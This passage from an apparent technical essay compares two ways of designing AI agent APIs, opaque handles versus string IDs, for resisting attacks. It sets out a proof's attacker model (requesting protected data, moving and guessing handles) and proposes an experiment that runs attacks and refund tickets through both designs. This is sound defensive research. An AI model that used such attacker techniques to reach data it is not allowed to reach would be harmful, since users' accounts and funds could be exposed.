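Ma and Schmid's proof for SecureClaw's random handles shows how such assumptions can guide testing. In the proof, the attacker may request protected data, move handles between the agent's internal channels and try guessed handles on any interface that is supposed to reject unknown ones. The proof also lists what the attacker may learn anyway, including the handles themselves, their expiry times and whether the policy allowed a request. A tester can check what the proof assumes, such as whether every interface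 in the running system rejects unknown handles.

### A direct comparison of the two designs

No published experiment seems to give the same model the same tasks through both designs. The Scala experiments by Odersky and colleagues come closest, but the API methods take string IDs in both the tool calls and the typed programs.

Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to set up. The researchers could build both APIs on one billing system, with a central gateway for the ID checks to keep the comparison fair, and run the same tickets and attacks through each. They would record attempts, breaches, correct refunds and requests for human approval separately. The results would show whether a model performs worse with labels like `invoice#1` than with invoice numbers.

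But it wouldn't show which design is safer. If programmers have implemented both correctly, an attacker who controls Ada's session gets at most $50 on invoice 204 either way. The case for references is that programmers will make fewer mistakes with them as the API grows, so the experiment has to include programmers. Several teams could each add the same ten methods to one of the two APIs, without knowing which tests would follow. The researchers would then run the refusal, reachability and budget tests on the resulting APIs, and compare how many flaws each design had, how many invoices each flaw exposed and how long the work took.
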